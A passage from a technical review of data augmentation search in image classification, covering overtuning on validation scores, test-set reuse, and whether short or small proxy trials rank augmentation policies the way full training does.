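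The language model wrote each program without building on earlier attempts. For one pool of 114 programs, the prompt included elaborate instructions for following the scientific method. For a second pool, with 83 programs scored on both measures, the prompt left those instructions out. Smith then simulated searches of different sizes by drawing $N$ programs from a pool, picking the one with the highest low-compute score, and looking up its result on the fuller benchmark. Smith repeated this 5,000 times for each $N$.

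In the pool without the elaborate instructions, larger searches led to better programs until the improvement levelled off, much as the normal model predicts. In the other pool, which was larger, they led to worse programs. For most programs in both pools, a higher score on the benchmark used for selection went with a higher score on the fuller benchmark. But the program with the highest selection score in the larger pool, which Smith calls pathological, did badly on the fuller benchmark. A draw of 15 programs has only a 12 or 13% chance of including that program. Larger draws are more likely to include it, and the search selects it whenever they do.

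So the decline comes from one program out of 197, and Smith doesn't report the size of the decline. Another pool written from the same prompt might contain no such program, or several. The case is still useful because the proxy score was a reasonable guide for nearly all the programs, and a researcher who checked its correlation with the fuller benchmark on a small sample would probably have found nothing wrong.

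Searches that build on their own results can lead to even worse choices. In one of Smith's runs, the language model kept revising its program to raise the proxy score. The program's score on the fuller benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 midway through, then fell to 0.699. The best score on the fuller benchmark in either pool was 0.876, from a program with only a middling proxy score.

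## How often does tuning on validation scores backfire?

The reversal in Smith's experiment came from one program out of 197, so it can't show how common such reversals are. Much better data on their frequency come from hyperparameter tuning, though these data cover hyperparameters in general, not augmentation. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. Several research groups have published complete search histories, with a validation score and a test score for every setting they tried.

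The two problems do have the same form. Marrie, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *SLACK*, a method for learning augmentation policies, write the task as

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the policy, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the error on the validation or training set. If $\phi$ is a learning rate instead of a policy, the same formula describes ordinary tuning. The same failures are therefore possible in both, but not necessarily at the same rate.

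### Ng, and Cawley and Talbot

In *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data* (1997), Andrew Ng argued that the candidate with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error, because validation error is a noisy estimate. He proposed estimating how many candidates a researcher can compare before the search starts to fit the noise, and then choosing one from somewhat below the top of the ranking. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reports that this method beat the usual choice on noisy artificial data but was too cautious when there was less noise.

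Cawley and Talbot, in *On Overfitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), attributed overfitting in model selection to the variance of the score used to choose a model. On artificial data, they showed validation performance improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real data was weaker. A more flexible version of one method, with more hyperparameters to tune, could do better in validation and worse on test data than a simpler version. They did not measure how often tuning makes test performance worse.

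### Overtuning and its measures

Schneider and colleagues follow the leader of a search, meaning the candidate with the best validation score so far. Let $w_t$ be the leader after $t$ trials, $M$ a validation score and $G$ true performance, with higher values better. (Their own definitions use errors, which reverses the signs.) Then

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \max_{s\le t} G_{w_s} - G_{w_t}$$

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\max_{s\le t} G_{w_s} - G_{w_t}}{\max_{s\le t} G_{w_s} - G_{w_1}}$$

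Overtuning is how much worse the current leader's true performance is than that of the best earlier leader. Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest true gain that any leader made over the first setting tried. At a value of 1, the search has lost everything it gained, and above 1, the final choice is worse than the first setting. The third measure, meta-overfitting, is the leader's optimism, $M_{w_t} - G_{w_t}$.

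A short invented search illustrates the differences.

| Trial | Validation accuracy | True accuracy | New leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 79.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 82.0 | 81.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | No |
| 4 | 84.0 | 82.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 83.0 | 80.5 | No |
| 6 | 85.0 | 80.0 | Yes |

After trial 4 there is no overtuning, although the leader's score is two points too high. After trial 6 the leader's true accuracy is 80%, two points below that of the leader at trial 4. The best leader had gained three points over trial 1, so relative overtuning is 2/3. Optimism is five points. The best candidate tried was trial 3, which never led. The final leader is three points less accurate, a shortfall that Schneider and colleagues call test regret. If trial 6 had a true accuracy of 78.5%, relative overtuning would be 3.5/3, or 1.17, and the researcher would have done better to stop after one trial.

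Overtuning requires an error in some leader's score, but an inflated score doesn't always cause it. Low overtuning also doesn't mean that a search was good. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that tries only one setting, which has a test error of 35%. Another search tries ten settings and ends with a test error of 22%, after replacing a leader whose test error was 20%. The second search is clearly better, even though it is the only one that overtuned.

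### Seven collections of search histories

Schneider and colleagues computed these measures for seven published collections: FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo and "reshuffling". Most contain tabular data, meaning rows and columns as in a spreadsheet. All the searches drew settings at random or took them from a fixed grid that can be treated the same way.

| Collection | Models and tasks | Settings per search | Overtuning |
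|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Deep networks, 18 tasks, some with images | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms, 45 datasets | About 400 | Mostly in classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms, 176 classification datasets | About 29 | More with two classes than with many |
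| TabRepo | 9 algorithms, 175 datasets | At least 30 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| Reshuffling | 4 algorithms, 10 two-class datasets | 500 | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |

Across all the collections, about 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of runs, which Schneider and colleagues call severe, the search ended with a setting no better than the first one tried. In most of the collections, that first setting was chosen at random.

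These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Relative overtuning is unstable or undefined when there is almost nothing to gain. The remaining severe cases make up about 6% of all runs. Tuning may also have done harm in some of the excluded runs. If the first setting was truly the best leader, the possible gain is zero and the run is excluded, even if the search then moved to worse settings.

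"Severe" can also describe a very small loss. A search that could have gained 0.2 points but ended 0.1 points below its starting score has a relative overtuning of 1.5. Measurement error probably adds some false cases. Schneider and colleagues estimate true performance on a finite test set, so the scores are noisy. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so an earlier leader can look better than the final one by luck.

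The pooled shares also reflect tabular data more than deep learning, because FCNet, LCBench and PD1 together contribute only about 120 runs, by the paper's counts, while the reshuffling collection alone contributes 14,400. Those three have the longest searches and the least overtuning, so a large number of candidates isn't enough to cause it. This fits the model of scores as true performance plus noise, in which a long search does little harm if the real differences between candidates are large compared with the noise. PD1 is the closest of the seven to image augmentation, since it includes networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it varies only optimizer settings.

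### What makes overtuning more likely

The reshuffling collection comes from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), which tested every combination of learning algorithm, metric, amount of data and splitting method. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 14,400 random searches to separate the effects of these factors. The model's coefficients imply the following chances of at least some overtuning on a typical dataset after 500 trials scored by accuracy. "One split" means training on 80% of the examples and validating on the rest. "Repeated" means five-fold cross-validation done five times with different folds.

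| Learning algorithm | One split, 500 examples | Repeated, 500 examples | One split, 5,000 examples | Repeated, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 34% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| Neural network | 64% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| CatBoost (many small decision trees) | 72% | 62% | 58% | 46% |

XGBoost, another method built from decision trees, falls between the neural network and CatBoost. The combined figures are rough because the model leaves out interactions, such as repeated cross-validation helping one algorithm more than another. The ranking of algorithms also doesn't hold in TabZilla, where methods in the same family as CatBoost were relatively robust and neural networks were more prone to overtuning.

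Log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers, gave slightly higher odds of overtuning than accuracy, but the overtuning was much smaller when it occurred. One likely reason for the lower odds with accuracy is that accuracy on 100 validation examples moves in steps of a whole percentage point, so the top-scoring configuration changes less often. ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, roughly doubled the odds compared with accuracy, but the relative losses were also smaller.

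The fitted odds of overtuning rise with search length, more than doubling by about trial 380 of 500, and then level off. This is expected in a random search, because trial $t$ has only a $1/t$ chance of beating every earlier trial. A search of 500 trials therefore finds a new best about seven times on average, and only 0.7 of those come in the last 250 trials.

But counting trials can understate the number of comparisons. In *GeNeX*, Pintelas and Livieris (2026) consider a researcher who trains $N$ networks and keeps the best of $q$ epochs from each, which makes $Nq$ comparisons. They derive an upper limit of $s\sqrt{2\log(Nq)}$ on the optimism, where $s$ measures the noise in one score. For 50 networks, the limit is 2.8$s$ if each network is scored once and 4.3$s$ if each is scored 200 times. The real increase should be smaller, since a network changes little from one epoch to the next.

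Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with HEBO and SMAC3, two programs that use a statistical model of earlier scores to choose what to try next (Bayesian optimization). With 250 trials, both programs slightly raised the odds of overtuning but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. HEBO's final choices had a test regret 0.002 lower than those of random search, on the ROC AUC scale from 0 to 1, while SMAC3's showed no clear difference. Learning from earlier scores was therefore no more harmful here than searching at random, although it can exploit noise more directly.

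### Repeated cross-validation and early stopping

Repeated cross-validation was the most dependable remedy, but it reduced the optimism of the validation score more than it improved the choice of candidate. In the comparison of search programs, a random search with the elastic net, one split and 500 examples had an average optimism of 0.059 and a test regret of 0.022. Repeated cross-validation lowered optimism by 0.044 and test regret by 0.009. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowered optimism by almost the same amount, 0.045, but lowered test regret more, by 0.016. Repeated cross-validation also needs 25 training runs per candidate instead of one, which is practical for a linear model but rarely for a large image network.

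Stopping the search early takes much less computation. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule by Makarova and colleagues that ends a search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the score of the best setting so far. When they added the rule to HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, the odds of overtuning fell by about 40%, but early stopping made the final choice worse on test data nearly as often as it made it better. Some searches stopped before they found a better setting. Cross-validation had already made overtuning mild in these runs, which left little for early stopping to improve, so the result might differ with a single split.

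### A new split for every candidate

Reshuffling means splitting the data into training and validation sets again for each candidate. Nagler and colleagues found that this often helps, and their theory offers a reason, even though scoring every candidate on the same examples has the advantage of cancelling out the random variation they share.

Similar settings produce similar models, which tend to get the same examples wrong. With a fixed split, one unlucky draw of validation examples can therefore lower the scores of all the settings near the true optimum at once, and raise the scores of a whole group of worse ones. New splits make these errors more independent, so at least one of the good settings is likely to get a fair or lucky score. The cost is that a bad setting can also get lucky on its own. Nagler and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on the expected shortfall:

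$$\mathbb{E}[\text{shortfall}] \le \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\big[\,8 + B(\tau) - A(\tau)\,\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of hyperparameters, and $\tau$ falls as the errors become more independent. $B$ reflects the danger that a bad setting wins by luck, and $A$ reflects the chance that a good one does. Reshuffling raises both. In simulations, reshuffling helped when many settings were nearly as good as the best and their errors were only weakly related. It hurt when the errors were strongly related, because the fixed scores were then close to the true values plus a constant.

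With a single split that holds out 20% of the data, reshuffling cuts the covariance between two candidates' errors to a fifth. Reshuffling has almost no effect with cross-validation, because every example is used for validation exactly once however the folds are drawn. The experiments agreed with this. Reshuffled single splits led to final choices about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. But with log loss and small datasets, reshuffling usually made the final choice worse. Nagler and colleagues' theory assumes that the loss changes little when the training data change slightly, which tends not to hold for very sensitive losses.

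When Schneider and colleagues pooled all metrics and splitting methods, reshuffling slightly increased both the odds and the size of overtuning. For single splits scored by ROC AUC, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and led to better choices, with test regret falling by 0.006. It also made the reported score much less accurate, as optimism rose by 0.055.

The argument for reshuffling depends on candidates having close neighbours, as different strengths of rotation do. Five unrelated generators have no such neighbours, so a researcher comparing them should probably keep the images fixed.

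### Little overfitting in Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, lets entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set. When a contest closes, the organizers score the final entries on a private set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these contests as clear evidence that repeated use of a test set leads to overfitting.

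Roelofs and colleagues checked about a hundred contests for overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They found little evidence that the scores were substantially optimistic, according to Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the result more narrowly, as no significant overfitting in the classification contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public scores also predicted the private ranking well.

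Validation set size explains much of the difference from the tabular searches. Holding out a fifth of 500 examples leaves 100 for validation, and at 80% accuracy the standard error of one score is four percentage points. With 10,000 validation examples, it is 0.4 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 1.3 points too high on a set that large, if their errors were independent.

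Different models' mistakes are usually related, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this second explanation in its title. If two models are both 90% accurate on 10,000 images and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on 18% of the images, and the difference between their scores will have a standard error of 0.42 points. If they make mostly the same mistakes, so that exactly one is right on only 4% of the images, the standard error is 0.2 points. Contest entrants who start from the same public code and pretrained networks would tend to produce models that make mostly the same mistakes.

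A determined entrant could still inflate a score far more by submitting random answers, keeping those that happen to score well and combining them by vote. *The Benchmark Lottery* explains that after $i$ submissions, this can raise the score on $N$ test examples above the true performance by an amount of order $\sqrt{i/N}$, which is on the order of ten percentage points for 100 submissions and 10,000 examples. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) stress in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that how people use a test set matters as well as how often. Ordinary tuning is much weaker than this attack because someone choosing a learning rate or an augmentation policy can't set the answer to each image separately.

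More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They chose the best of 30 random settings by either validation accuracy or test accuracy. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, which has a pool of 60,000 images, and by 1.26 to 2.81 points on RTE, a language task with a pool of 2,767 examples. When they scored the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on a separate set of 2,000 images, the settings chosen each way performed equally well within the noise.

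The ranking of the eight network designs on each benchmark hardly changed either. Across five benchmarks, only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places, and both had been nearly tied. This is reassuring for leaderboards, where every design gets a similar boost from being tuned on the test set. It is weaker evidence about choosing among augmentations for one network, because the network's true accuracies under different augmentations can be much closer together than those of different designs.

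### Direct evidence from augmentation

In *Ctrl-A*, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) tested for optimism in an augmentation method itself. Ctrl-A adjusts the strengths of 15 image transformations while a network trains. Every five epochs, it applies each transformation to validation images at increasing strength and measures how quickly accuracy falls. It then limits each transformation to a strength the network can tolerate, and strengthens or weakens the whole policy to keep the ratio of training loss to validation loss near a target.

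Because the validation images guide the policy, the network could become more accurate on them than on other images. To check, Christensen and colleagues randomly divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 8,000 that guided the augmentation and 2,000 that did not. They trained a small network, a version of LeNet, with three targets for the loss ratio and tested whether accuracy was higher on the 8,000. The p-values were 0.69, 0.89 and 0.31, so the tests gave no statistical support for higher validation accuracy.

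A test of this size can detect only a fairly large gap. Christensen and colleagues repeat their experiments five times unless they state otherwise. At an accuracy of around 60%, the difference between the two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.55 points from the choice of images alone. The test would detect a true gap of around 1.5 points four times out of five. Picking the best of 50 equally good policies on 8,000 images would inflate the winner's score by about 1.2 points if the noise were independent, and the test would miss a gap of that size about one time in three. The test also treats the two accuracies as unrelated groups. Comparing them within each run would have removed the variation between seeds and made the test more sensitive.

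There was also little reason to expect a large gap. Ctrl-A steers towards a target ratio instead of picking the highest of many scores, so lucky scores are less likely to accumulate. The validation set was also large, with 8,000 images compared with 1,000 in the method's main experiments. The result is good evidence against severe overfitting in this method, but it tells us little about a search that keeps the top scorer. It also doesn't measure overtuning, which would require knowing whether an earlier policy was truly better.

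In the same paper, Christensen and colleagues ran a more ordinary search to tune RandAugment for comparison with Ctrl-A. RandAugment has two settings, which control how many transformations to apply to each image and how strongly. They tried 16 combinations and scored each on 1,000 validation images. The tuned version reached 95.32% on the CIFAR-10 test set. TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation at a random strength and needs no search, reached 95.21% with the same transformations. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.17 points, so the search brought no clear gain and did no visible harm. At this accuracy, the noise in one score on 1,000 images is about 0.7 points, several times the difference between the two methods.

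Christensen and colleagues chose Ctrl-A's defaults (two transformations per image and a loss ratio of 2) after comparing accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set. The later CIFAR-10 results may therefore be too high, though the figures from Fregonara and colleagues suggest the effect is small with this many images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark they had not used to choose the settings, Ctrl-A with the same defaults still beat TrivialAugment by about 0.8 points with each of two networks.

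CIFAR-10 is a mild test of overtuning, because the tabular searches overtuned most when data were scarce. The flower search by Goldfeder and colleagues is closer to those conditions, and its winning tree did worse than random ones over a few runs. Establishing overtuning there would require fully training a network with each tree that successively led the search, then comparing all the networks on the test set.

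## Does the augmentation that wins a small or short trial win in full training?

Training a network fully for every candidate would take too much computing time for most searches. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) tried about 15,000 policies per dataset. They estimated that the CIFAR-10 search took 5,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or 20 minutes per policy. To keep trials that short, they trained a small network for 120 epochs on 4,000 images. They trained some of their final networks for 1,800 epochs on 50,000 images, showing the network about 190 times as many images. Even with the small network, trials of that length would have taken over a century of GPU time in total.

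A reduced trial has to rank the candidates in the same order as full training would, at least near the top, but it doesn't have to predict their final accuracy. If every candidate scored ten points lower in the trial than in full training, the search would still choose the right one.

### How AutoAugment searches

An AutoAugment policy consists of five sub-policies, and each sub-policy is a pair of image operations applied in a fixed order. Every operation has a type (16 options, such as rotating, shearing or changing the brightness), a probability of being used (11 values) and a strength (10 values). One sub-policy for photographs of house numbers shears the image sideways with probability 0.9 at strength 7, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. With ten operations in a policy, the number of possible policies is

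$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

A small neural network, the controller, generates each policy by making 30 choices in a row: a type, a probability and a strength for each of the ten operations. A second network, a Wide-ResNet-40-2 (40 layers deep and twice the basic width), then trains from scratch on the 4,000 images, with one of the five sub-policies picked at random for each image. Its accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring policies more likely next time. When the search ends, Cubuk and colleagues join the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies, which makes the result depend less on one lucky score. They then use the joined policy to train large networks on all the data.

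They cut the number of images more than the number of epochs because each sub-policy has to act on the images many times before the network benefits. They found that a network trained with five sub-policies needs more than 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully.

The policy worked well in full training. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10, error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 3.9% with ordinary flips and crops, 3.1% with Cutout (blanking out a square of the image) and 2.6% with AutoAugment added. To test whether a policy fits only the dataset it was found on, Cubuk and colleagues applied the policy they had found on 6,000 ImageNet images, unchanged, to five other datasets. Error fell on all five, for example from 6.7% to 4.6% on flowers and from 13.5% to 11.0% on pets. They considered this clear evidence that AutoAugment does not overfit.

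The transfer is good evidence that the policy doesn't merely exploit quirks of those 6,000 images. But the policy was compared only with standard preprocessing, so one drawn at random from the same search space might have transferred as well. Random policies were tested on CIFAR-10, where their average error was 3.1%, half a percentage point higher than the searched policy's. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019), which describes a search that needs less compute, reports a smaller difference with the same type of network. Over three runs each, the average error was 2.6% for searched policies and 2.7% for random ones.

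Transfer to other datasets also can't show that a small trial finds the right strength for a large network, because a policy that is too weak for every dataset could still beat standard preprocessing on all of them.

### Larger networks and datasets need stronger distortion

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), a team that included three of AutoAugment's makers, tested this directly in *RandAugment*. They trained Wide-ResNets of seven widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, applied one random transformation to each image, and varied the strength from 0 to 30, averaging 20 runs per setting. The best strength rose steadily with the width of the network. It also rose with the number of training images when they kept the network fixed and tried eight training set sizes.

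The first result is easy to explain, since a wider network can memorize more and so has more to gain from images that keep changing. The second surprised the researchers, because a small dataset is easier to memorize and so might be expected to need stronger augmentation. Small datasets did gain more from augmentation, but the best strength for them was lower. The researchers guess that strong distortion leaves too little usable signal when there are few images.

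A search that uses both a small network and a small subset of the data therefore has two sources of bias toward augmentation that is too weak for the final run. Testing more candidates or seeds would not correct this systematic error, and repeating the small trial would only make a researcher more certain of the wrong strength.

RandAugment has so few settings to tune that it doesn't need a separate trial. It picks $N$ transformations for each image uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at one strength $M$. That leaves around a hundred possible policies, so it is practical to tune by trying a handful on the actual task and network. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the best settings were $N=1$ and $M=2$ for a narrow Wide-ResNet-28-2, but $N=2$ and $M=14$ for the Wide-ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide.

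The wrong strength barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 97.4% with AutoAugment and 97.3% with RandAugment. When Cubuk and colleagues trained the same network on only 4,000 images, the number used in the AutoAugment search, AutoAugment led by 87.7% to 86.8%. Its lead was larger at this scale partly because training on the full dataset leaves less error to remove. On ImageNet, the methods tied at 77.6% with the smallest network, ResNet-50, and RandAugment led by 0.6 points with two larger ones. One would expect this if policies from small trials suit large networks less well, but it isn't a clean test because the AutoAugment figures for ImageNet come from other papers.

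### A subset of the data may be enough

Other results give more support to small subsets. *ASP* (2023), which proposes a way of choosing a representative subset, compares 36 training settings at several subset sizes. With about 30% of the data, the settings ranked in nearly the same order as with all of it. But this is mostly evidence about tuning in general, because the only augmentation varied was the probability of flipping an image. The settings also combined three learning rates with two choices each of momentum and label smoothing, and a learning rate that is clearly too high or too low would probably do badly on any subset.

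*Faster AutoAugment* reports a more direct comparison, in which policies searched on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a final error of 3.7% and policies searched on all 50,000 gave 3.8%. An earlier method, Fast AutoAugment, showed the same small difference. This seems to contradict the RandAugment experiment, but both of these methods look for transformations whose results still resemble real images, instead of ranking policies by how well a network learns from them in a small trial. How much a rotated dog resembles a dog doesn't depend much on how many dogs are in the training set, so the size of the subset should matter less.

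### Augmentation matters most late in training

Shortening the trial may do more damage than using fewer images. In *Improving Auto-Augment via Augmentation-Wise Weight Sharing*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each of three augmentation policies, and the ranking of the three changed repeatedly during training. They then used the AutoAugment policy only at the start or only at the end of training. They repeated each experiment eight times, and augmenting at the end always gave a better network than augmenting for the same number of epochs at the start.

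They had expected this because networks overfit mainly in the later stages of training, and augmentation mainly works by preventing overfitting. A trial that stops early measures a candidate before its main benefit appears, while its slower start still lowers its score.

Tian and colleagues used this result to design a trial that needs less compute. They train one network for 200 epochs with operations drawn uniformly at random, then train a copy of it for ten more epochs with each candidate policy. With 500 candidates this takes 5,200 epochs, compared with 105,000 if each had a separate 210-epoch run. They report a strong correlation between scores in these trials and accuracy after full training. The trial may still be biased, because every candidate inherits a network that has already adapted to random augmentation. A policy that helps only when used from the start of training would look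 worse than it is.

### No search at all

Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed even the two settings and applied one random transformation at a random strength to each image. They then reran several rival methods in their own code so that all used the same networks and training schedule. The table gives test accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, for a Wide-ResNet-28-10. SVHN is a benchmark of house-number photographs.

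| Method | Search cost, in full training runs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 40 to 800 | 97.31 ± 0.22 | 82.91 ± 0.41 | 97.99 ± 0.06 |
| RandAugment | 4 to 80 | 97.12 ± 0.14 | 83.10 ± 0.32 | 98.06 ± 0.04 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 1 | 97.43 ± 0.09 | 83.27 ± 0.13 | not run |
| TrivialAugment, RandAugment's range of strengths | 0 | 97.46 ± 0.09 | 83.54 ± 0.12 | 98.05 ± 0.02 |
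| TrivialAugment, wider range | 0 | 97.46 ± 0.06 | 84.33 ± 0.17 | 98.11 ± 0.03 |

The three searched methods used their published policies, so the comparison is between the policies those searches found and no search. The searched policies were never clearly better.

The CIFAR-10 column may understate the differences between augmentation methods. Christensen and colleagues found that a common way of training this same network on CIFAR-10 can hide them. The methods differ more in the CIFAR-100 column, where the wider range of strengths has the largest effect, adding 0.8 points to the same method.

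So even a method without tuning leaves one choice, the range of distortion strengths. Only the wide network benefited from stronger distortion, which fits the pattern from the RandAugment experiment. With the narrower Wide-ResNet-40-2, the wider range lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.62% to 96.32% and made no clear difference on CIFAR-100.

Müller and Hutter also ran a search that didn't rely on short trials. They trained the Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with each of 90 RandAugment settings, chose the best on 10,000 held-out images and trained again with it. This procedure took 91 training runs and reached 96.42% accuracy, while a single run of TrivialAugment averages 96.62%. The limited search space probably explains this result better than a bad proxy would, since RandAugment applies one fixed strength to every image and no setting reproduces TrivialAugment's mixture of weak and strong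 distortion. Müller and Hutter found that a mixture of only two strengths, none and maximum, did about as well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as all 31 strengths.

### One epoch against twenty

These comparisons show that searched policies often fail to win, but they don't measure how well a short trial predicts a longer one. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) measured this in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, which extended their earlier one-epoch search on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and SVHN and added longer training.

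As before, a program generated 6,000 transformations per dataset, and the researchers scored each by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with it for one epoch. They call this brute-force search. They also had two code language models, OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write transformations. Each model wrote ten in its original form and 270 more while being fine-tuned on pairs of transformations ordered by one-epoch accuracy. The researchers then took the ten highest scorers from each of the five sources (brute-force search, the two original models, and the same two models during fine-tuning) and trained a new network with each transformation for 20 epochs. For comparison, they ran AutoAugment, RandAugment, TrivialAugment and no augmentation once each with default settings.

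On CIFAR-10 the best accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Source of the augmentation | Candidates scored | After 1 epoch | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 6,000 | 61.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.7 | 88.8 |
| OlympicCoder, fine-tuned | 270 | 59.0 | 86.3 |
| No augmentation | 1 | 58.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 10 | 51.4 | 81.4 |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 47.1 | 87.3 |
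| TrivialAugment | 1 | 46.7 | 80.4 |
| AutoAugment | 1 | 40.8 | 75.4 |
| RandAugment | 1 | 35.5 | 71.5 |

After one epoch, the network without augmentation leads the one with TrivialAugment by nearly 12 points. After 20 epochs, it trails by almost 4 points. Anyone running a search that compared the two after one epoch would have concluded that augmentation is harmful, from a gap far too large to be noise.

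In the first epoch every image is new to the network, so it can't yet have memorized anything, and distorted images are harder to learn from. After 20 epochs, a network trained without augmentation has seen the same images 20 times, while TrivialAugment has produced a different version of most of them each time. The same reversal happened on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, training without augmentation led by 23.5% to 15.2% after one epoch but trailed by 43.4% to 48.1% after 20. On SVHN, it led by 85.8% to 83.1% after one epoch, but TrivialAugment finished about a point ahead.

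Twenty epochs may still be too few. At that point, AutoAugment and RandAugment still score lower on CIFAR-10 than no augmentation, although both clearly beat ordinary flips and crops in the 200-epoch runs by Cubuk and colleagues. Those runs used different networks and image sizes, so the comparison isn't proof, but the order in the last column could well change again with longer training.

### How well the short trial predicts the longer one

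Shrestha and colleagues then compared each retrained candidate's one-epoch score with its accuracy after 20 epochs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measurements rank the candidates in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Candidates | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
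|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet | 41 | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 43 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 42 | 0.024 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 43 | −0.024 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.756 means that the one-epoch trial puts about 78% of pairs in the right order. At 0.470 the figure is about 66%, and at zero it is 50%, the same as chance. A researcher can't tell from the one-epoch scores alone how strong the correlation is in a given search.

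A correlation near zero can also arise because the candidates are too alike, and these candidates had mostly reached the retraining stage by scoring well. Shrestha and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the two networks' one-epoch scores on the same 6,000 transformations. The correlation was 0.853 across all the transformations and 0.816 across those whose ResNet score fell within the range of the retrained candidates, from 35.0% to 61.2%.

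In this control, largely the same transformations did well after one epoch on two different networks trained separately, so one-epoch scores are reproducible and not mostly noise. They reliably measure how quickly a network can learn from the transformed images.

It is weaker evidence that the candidates weren't too alike, because the restricted range still contains 5,548 of the 6,000 transformations, while the retrained candidates are concentrated near the top. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that two one-epoch scores agree more easily than a one-epoch score and a 20-epoch score. Settling the matter would require retraining candidates from the whole range of scores, which might well show that one epoch is enough to discard the worst transformations. The results so far show only that one epoch can't rank the retrained candidates on two of the three datasets with a ResNet.

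Within the 20-epoch runs, accuracy after ten epochs had a rank correlation with final accuracy of 0.918 on CIFAR-10, 0.835 on CIFAR-100 and 0.882 on SVHN. These figures overstate how well a separate ten-epoch trial would predict final accuracy, because the two accuracies come from the same run, with the same seed and the same order of images. Such a trial would also save only half the compute of a 20-epoch run.

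Searching with a faster network seems to be a safer way to save compute. After 20 epochs, the ResNet and MobileNetV2 accuracies of the 43 CIFAR-10 candidates had a rank correlation of 0.855, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a search can use whichever network is faster. This doesn't quite contradict the RandAugment finding that the best augmentation strength depends on network width. Their candidates are very different programs, and the same programs can work well on both networks even if the best strength differs between them.

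### Training a generator on the wrong score

On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning two language models on pairs ordered by one-epoch accuracy raised the best one-epoch score by about 8 points for each model, but lowered the best accuracy after 20 epochs. The best transformation from the fine-tuned OlympicCoder reached 48.7% after 20 epochs, against 54.4% from the original model. For Qwen, the figures were 49.1% and 58.3%. The fine-tuned models did worse even though they had written 27 times as many candidates.

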